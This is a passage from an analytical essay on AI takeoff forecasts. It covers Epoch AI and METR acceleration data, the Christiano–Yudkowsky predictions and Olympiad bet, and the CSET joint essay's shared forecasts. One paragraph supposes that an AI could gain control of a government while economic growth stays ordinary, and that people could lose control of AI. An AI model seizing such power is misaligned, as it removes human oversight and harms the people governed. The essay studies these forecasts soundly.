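The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* describes this as a 90% acceleration and reports that growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% in October 2024. Both changes roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and with greater use of reinforcement learning. The faster pace has been fairly steady since, with an Epoch AI update from September 2026 putting it at 14 points a year since September 2024.

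Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the shape of the change by fitting eight curves to the early data. The curves ranged from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. The researchers checked how well each curve predicted the next six months, then added another data point and repeated the test.

On the ECI, METR's horizons and a mathematics index, two straight lines predicted the data best, one for reasoning models and one for other models. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several curves that keep accelerating did almost as well, so the test doesn't establish a precise growth rate. The two lines describe the change well, but nobody could have used them to forecast it in 2022, because they rely on a distinction that became useful only once reasoning models existed.

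The fourth metric, from a set of unusual machine-learning tasks called WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. It has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it was not a severe test.

A test for a single break can also give a positive result when the pace rose gradually. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* warns that real accelerations might be more continuous. If the pace had climbed evenly from 4 to 19 points a year over four years, it would have averaged about 8 in the first half and 15 in the second, as Epoch AI found. Had the climb continued, the average since September 2024 would be about 17 points a year instead of the actual 14. This difference is only modest evidence against a continuous climb, because the ECI scores of leading models are uncertain by several points.

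The accounts read this record differently:

| Account | The change in 2024 | The steady pace since |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual progress | A new method with plenty of easy gains | Expected until those gains run out |
| Feedback loop | Probably too early for AI to have caused it | Evidence against a climb lasting years |
| Bottleneck | A better method, with people still setting the pace | Expected before full automation |
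| Missing ingredient | Progress in the existing kind of AI | Little evidence either way |

AI probably did not cause the 2024 acceleration by speeding up research, because studies had still not shown that it made engineers faster in early 2025. The gradualist reading can also be tested, because it predicts a slowdown that *METR Time Horizons* dates to 2026 or 2027.

The three metrics that sped up can't show whether reasoning was a missing ingredient of general agency. One change in method brought both a jump and a steeper slope, which could be evidence that it was. But the metrics mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers, and an ingredient of general agency should have helped in other fields too.

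### The newer evidence from Anthropic

METR found that the pace at Anthropic had nearly doubled, a more recent change that the public trend may not show. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. At face value, the near-doubling is like the extraordinary year in the worked case, which raised the probability of the threshold account from 30% to 72%.

That calculation assumes the measurement is right. If there is a 30% chance of measuring an acceleration when none has happened, the probability of the threshold account rises only to about 45%. The 30% is invented, but there are reasons to worry about a false alarm. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an earlier analysis of Mythos, suggests that Anthropic may have optimised its models more heavily for its internal benchmarks. It also raises the possibility that an unusually large amount of training compute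 had produced a temporary jump, but this fits poorly with METR's later finding about compute.

Outsiders can't easily estimate the chance of a false alarm. In a statement quoted by ETV Bharat, McCandlish accepted that Anthropic's redactions make METR's work harder to check. He said revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would help other developers go faster too.

Staff estimates of their own productivity add very little evidence. The Indian Express reports that in informal polls and interviews, staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported a few months earlier. According to Infobae, METR considered the poll answers very weak evidence because people gave them with little effort and individual gains don't translate directly into faster progress for the company. Enthusiastic staff might have given similar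 answers even if research had hardly sped up.

Even a reliable doubling would not favour a threshold over every kind of gradual progress. Christiano also expected AI to double the pace of AI research, and suggested that the next doubling might come sooner. His view and a feedback threshold both make METR's finding fairly probable, so it counts mainly against the view that AI would have little effect on research. One doubling can't distinguish Christiano's view from a sudden takeoff, because the difference depends on how long the acceleration lasts before AI becomes overwhelmingly powerful.

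## Which predictions have threshold accounts made in advance, and how have they fared?

Few forecasts in the takeoff debate can be checked yet, and most of those that can are about the speed of AI progress, which is a separate question from whether there is a threshold. Someone can expect very fast progress without any threshold, or expect a threshold that AI won't reach for decades.

### Christiano's test

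Christiano published the best-known test in February 2018, predicting that world output would double over "a complete 4 year interval" before it first doubled within a single year. He later put the probability of the opposite outcome at about 30%, and the probability of the more extreme world that Yudkowsky imagines at 10–20%.

The forecast is still open, because output normally grows by about 3% a year and would have to grow by about 19% a year to double in four years. It can't be settled until one of the two doublings happens, and by then AI will already have transformed the economy. Yudkowsky expects growth to stay ordinary until AI kills everyone, so if he is right, nobody will be alive to check the result. In the comments on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano's 2022 post about another forecast, he suggested settling earlier, for example if output grew by 50% in one year after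 growing by less than 10% the year before. He admitted that Yudkowsky would still find it very hard to win before 2045 unless the world ended.

Ordinary growth is still some evidence about takeoffs in the near future. If the first one-year doubling of output starts in January 2031, Christiano is right only if output also doubles between the start of 2027 and the end of 2030. Each year of 3% growth in that period means output must grow faster in the remaining years.

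| Ordinary years since the start of 2027 | Growth needed in each remaining year |
|---|---|
| 0 | 19% |
| 1 | 25% |
| 2 | 37% |
| 3 | 83% |

Each year of ordinary growth makes a takeoff that starts soon afterwards more likely to count as fast. But ordinary growth doesn't make such a takeoff more likely to happen, and Christiano could still be right if takeoff comes later.

The test also depends heavily on how fast AI's own output grows. *a slow takeoff might still look fast* illustrates this with a simple model in which AI is a perfect substitute for people, so total output is AI output plus human output. In the table, both start at 100 in year 0, then AI output triples every year while human output grows by 3% a year.

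| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth over the previous year |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1 | 90 | |
| −3 | 4 | 95 | 6% |
| −2 | 11 | 105 | 11% |
| −1 | 33 | 130 | 24% |
| 0 | 100 | 200 | 53% |
| 1 | 300 | 403 | 102% |

Total output more than doubles in the four years before year 0, so this takeoff counts as slow, even though annual growth rises from 6% to 102% within four years. If AI output grew tenfold a year instead, the economy would grow by only about 26% in the four years before its first one-year doubling, and Christiano's prediction would be wrong. AI output grows at a constant rate in both cases, and neither contains a threshold. So although Yudkowsky expects a "fast" result, it wouldn't show that AI had crossed a threshold.

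The word "slow" also causes confusion. AI Impacts notes that Bostrom used it for takeoffs lasting decades or centuries, and called those lasting months or years "moderate". Christiano had thought a fast takeoff by his definition would be unprecedented. But AI Impacts found possible precedents in estimates of world output between 10,000 BC and 4,000 BC, in which output doubled without first doubling over a period four times as long. Christiano accepted that he had probably been wrong, though he doubts the figures, which rest on rough estimates of ancient populations.

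A more basic objection is that world output may be the wrong thing to measure. Speeding up a whole economy requires companies to build factories, win customers and satisfy regulators. An AI might need much less time to gain control of a government. If it cost $10,000 an hour to run, it would be too expensive to replace most workers, but one copy could still be the power behind a political faction. Similarly, European powers ruled much of the Americas and dominated the oceans by 1700, but world output didn't accelerate noticeably until the nineteenth century. On this argument, people could lose control of AI while growth was still ordinary, or keep control for years after growth had accelerated.

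### The search for a bet

In their 2021 debate, Christiano offered to bet Yudkowsky on almost any number, including the economic value of language models, benchmark scores, wages and the size of industries. Yudkowsky mostly declined. He said he would use the same trend lines as any good forecaster until shortly before the end, so he had no special knowledge to bet on. Christiano found it strange that a deep truth about AI would surprise people like him at the end yet imply nothing unusual beforehand.

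Yudkowsky made one general forecast, that AI would take less and less time to go from first competence at a narrow task to surpassing the best humans, as it had taken less time in Go than in chess. Progress on ARC-AGI-2 fits this forecast, since models went from almost complete failure to well above the average person in nine months. But Christiano also expected future transitions to take years instead of decades, and more money and better methods would shorten them even if there were no threshold.

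Yudkowsky thought GPT-3 lacked a deep core of generality, so he also predicted that "GPT-6 or its kin" would contain at least one major architectural difference from it. Christiano expected larger models of the same kind to be enough, perhaps with a different training objective. To make the prediction testable, Christiano listed possible changes and Yudkowsky rated them as large or small. Christiano then pointed out that by these ratings the field was already making more than one large change a year. Yudkowsky replied that large changes are easy to try, but ones that work are much harder to find.

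Christiano and Yudkowsky never agreed on what would count, so the forecast is hard to score even now that GPT-6 exists. Much of the improvement in reasoning models, for example, came from reinforcement learning, which changes how developers train a network and can leave its architecture unchanged. Christiano could call this the new training objective he had allowed for, and Yudkowsky could call it the kind of new component he had expected.

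Yudkowsky and Christiano also named signs that would favour each other's views. Yudkowsky said that spending of more than $50 billion on a single project to build general AI would be weak evidence for Christiano's view. He guessed that spending of $10 trillion would be perhaps 20 times as likely on Christiano's view as on his own. Christiano said that slow growth of the AI industry, or AI that looked very smart but added little value, would be significant evidence for Yudkowsky's view. He thought these signs would need a lot of work before anyone could bet on them.

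### The Olympiad bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky found one clear disagreement, about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for secondary-school students. It has six problems worth seven points each, and contestants can sometimes win gold by solving only four. The bet was whether an AI built before the contest could win gold under the contest's time limits in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano put the chance at 8% and Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%.

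Christiano also gave 4% to an AI solving the hardest problem in any of those years. He had started with doubts about hard problems, but raised his odds for gold after looking at past papers and medal thresholds. A machine might win gold without much ability in a year with several easy problems. For example, a commenter who had been on the jury of a similar competition thought that a specialised program might have scored 35 of the 42 points at the 2015 Olympiad without being remotely able to solve the last problem.

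In July 2025, OpenAI announced that an unreleased reasoning model had performed at gold-medal level on the International Math Olympiad (IMO). According to the blog post *OpenAI’s gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, the company gave few details, and the claim still needed independent verification. Within days, a LessWrong post credited Google with a gold as well. There was some doubt about whether these results met the terms of the bet, which borrowed its rules from the IMO Grand Challenge, a public competition for AI. Those rules seemed to require developers to release their system openly before the first day. Yudkowsky had said in 2021 that he was forecasting the technical capability and thought little of this requirement. According to a comment on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, the prediction market on the bet resolved to "yes", and Christiano confirmed the result.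 That market covered only the gold medal, so it didn't settle his 4% forecast.

Yudkowsky had given the result a probability of 16%, and Christiano had given it 8%. By the scoring rule Christiano proposed, this earned Yudkowsky log₂(0.16/0.08) = 1 bit of credit. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have earned log₂(0.92/0.84), or about an eighth of a bit. Someone who trusted the two forecasters equally beforehand would now trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano. Christiano agreed with a commenter that this was too large an update, because neither man had thought about the question very carefully.

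Christiano had also written that a gold medal would raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, because it would suggest that engineering effort and social factors limit progress more than the steady scaling of models does. It would also raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. He didn't give the likelihoods behind these numbers, but we can calculate those for a hard takeoff. Going from 30% to 50% requires a likelihood ratio of 2.3. Combined with his overall 8% probability of gold, this implies that he gave gold about a 13% chance if a hard takeoff was coming and a 6% chance if it wasn't.

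Even so, he didn't think the bet tested the central dispute. Developers had spent little on proving theorems, so a surprise there would be weak evidence about whether progress is continuous in crowded fields. There was hardly any trend to extrapolate, and the work had little economic value. He said many other questions would have been more relevant, but that he and Yudkowsky hadn't managed to find one they disagreed on.

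The odds also show that both men thought gold unlikely. One commenter put it at 30%, and another thought most people in deep learning would go above 16%. Many of those people had no view about thresholds and just expected faster progress, so the result is much stronger evidence for shorter timelines than for a threshold. After the market resolved, one reader of the post said they had lost track of what the original disagreement was.

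### The joint essay

In July 2025, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) hosted a two-day workshop to try again. Thomas Larsen represented AI 2027, Sayash Kapoor represented AI as Normal Technology, and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini also took part. They looked for strongly held disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Carlini then drafted a joint essay for Asterisk, which the other authors revised until it represented their views. It lists eleven points of agreement.

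Five of the points are mostly forecasts. The first is that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI. When AI automates one task, people will probably be able to move to others, and companies will hand over work gradually as they come to trust the systems. The AI 2027 team added in a footnote that AI might stop being normal somewhat earlier, especially if it takes a long time to go from automating most jobs to automating nearly all of them. Both sides also agree that strong AGI would not be normal if it were built and deployed within a decade.

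They then forecast that AI would soon saturate most existing benchmarks, matching or beating human experts on every task in them. They thought it possible that by 2027 or 2028 a single system, without separate tuning for each test, would saturate every capability benchmark in the technical reports on GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, and even ARC-AGI-3. Because they called this only "possible", a failure would not have counted heavily against them.

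Narayanan and Kapoor think that a system can beat every expert on a programming test and still be unable to replace a programmer. They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. AI 2027 accepts that there is a gap between test scores and useful work but considers it smaller, and it treats some benchmarks as important evidence of how close AI research is to automation.

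The AI 2027 team agreed with Narayanan and Kapoor that AI might still fail at simple errands in 2029. The team thinks developers will probably fix these flaws within ten years, and plausibly within five, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to take much longer. Both groups thought that in early 2029 the world would probably look much as it did in 2025, with people still doing most jobs and AI unable to discover new science independently. They also agreed that AI would matter at least as much as the internet.

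The remaining six points concern safety and policy. The authors agree that nobody has solved the problem of making AI act as people intend, and that AI should not control critical systems such as nuclear weapons or data centres. They want more transparency and independent audits from AI companies, and more expertise in government. They think the spread of AI through the economy is generally good, and that a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous. The essay also quotes Narayanan and Kapoor's concession that they are more likely to be wrong if developers build self-improving AI.

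That concession is one of the few times either side names an event before strong AGI that would count against its own view, though people could still argue about what self-improvement means. A reader commenting on the essay asked whether AI would still be normal if it did 60–70% of AI research tasks while people supplied the creative ideas. The essay's first point implies that it would, because the tasks left to people would hold back the rest. The authors said they were working together on metrics that could distinguish their two futures in advance.

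The essay also records how the AI 2027 authors had changed their own forecasts within months.

| Forecaster | Median date for strong AGI, April 2025 | Median date in the joint essay |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 2028 | 2030 |
| Eli Lifland | 2031 | 2035 |
| Thomas Larsen | 2031 | 2033 |

They attributed the later dates to events since publication and to improvements in their model. They changed when they expected AI to reach the threshold, but all three still expected the same acceleration once it did.

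### The shared forecasts in late 2026

The benchmark forecast has done well. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small interactive games whose rules the player has to discover, and people can solve all of them. The best AI score was about 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026. In September, the ARC Prize Foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. It also reported a score of 99.9% with another harness, which used features OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in view. The foundation uses the lower score to compare models from different companies.

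Whether AI has saturated ARC-AGI-3 therefore depends on what counts as part of the AI. A customer cares about the whole product, including its supporting software, so 99.9% is the relevant figure for them. A researcher who wants to know what the model itself has learned would prefer the result from the standard harness. The two results came out on the same day, so the gap between them doesn't represent progress over time.

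AI progressed just as fast in mathematics. When Epoch AI's FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of exceptionally hard mathematics problems, appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. According to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* by the technology outlet QbitAI, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version in September 2026 and then solved the last problem no AI had solved. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. The joint essay doesn't mention FrontierMath, but the result fits its forecast.

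Both camps expected this success, so it isn't evidence for one over the other. It also doesn't show whether AI crossed a threshold, because two scores several months apart would look much the same whether progress jumped suddenly or rose steeply but steadily. A percentage score can also exaggerate the change, as it did in chess.

The forecast about scientific discovery looks more doubtful. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by a model it had not made public. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* reports that they include a proof of one case of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry. Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. OpenAI warned that those without Lean proofs could contain errors. Even with a Lean proof, a person must confirm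 that the formal statement matches the paper's claim.

If the main results hold up, the forecast may already have failed, more than two years before its 2029 deadline, since AI is unlikely to lose the ability by then. The authors could reply that mathematics isn't science in the sense they meant, or that the model didn't work independently. The essay defines neither term, so there is no agreed way to decide whether the forecast failed.

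A failed forecast would also count more against Narayanan and Kapoor than against the AI 2027 team. Narayanan and Kapoor didn't expect strong AGI any time soon, while the AI 2027 team agreed with this group of forecasts "only barely". Suppose, to use invented numbers, that Narayanan and Kapoor gave AI a 10% chance of making independent discoveries by early 2029 and the AI 2027 team gave it 45%. A confirmed discovery would then favour the AI 2027 team by 4.5 to 1. The forecast would have been much more useful if each author had published a probability.

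AI 2027's own forecast of a 1.5-fold speed-up in software progress by early 2026 follows more directly from its mechanism. The forecast looks about right compared with METR's later findings at Anthropic, although the two measure somewhat different things. It was also fairly risky, because some well-informed forecasters had expected a smaller effect. Its apparent accuracy supports the claim that the feedback loop is already operating, but doesn't show that the loop will become strong enough to sustain itself.

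### Forecasts that could fail before a threshold

The forecasts in the table could all prove false before AI reaches strong AGI. The forecast in the first row is broad because nobody has yet named a precursor for general agency.

| Mechanism or account | Forecast | What would count against it | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden variable | A named precursor appears before the ability does | The ability arrives without the precursor, or the precursor appears and nothing follows | Some success in very small networks |
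| Bottleneck | Partial automation speeds up research, but not dramatically | A fivefold acceleration while people still lead most of the work | Progress at Anthropic has nearly doubled in speed |
| Feedback loop that strengthens over years | Research speeds up well before full automation | Several years of steady efficiency growth inside laboratories as AI takes over more research | Early acceleration, from one laboratory's data |
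| Missing ingredient (Yudkowsky) | Models on the level of GPT-6 need a major change in architecture | General ability comes from scale and small changes alone | Unclear, because nobody defined "major" |
| New kind of algorithm (Byrnes) | No language model builds a billion-dollar company without human help | One such company | Not refuted |
| Gradual takeoff (Christiano) | AI doubles the pace of AI research before it becomes overwhelmingly powerful | Overwhelmingly powerful AI arrives with no such doubling before it | Partly supported by the acceleration at Anthropic |
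| Slow diffusion (Narayanan and Kapoor) | AI makes no independent scientific discoveries by early 2029 | A verified discovery that AI made on its own | In doubt since OpenAI's manuscripts |
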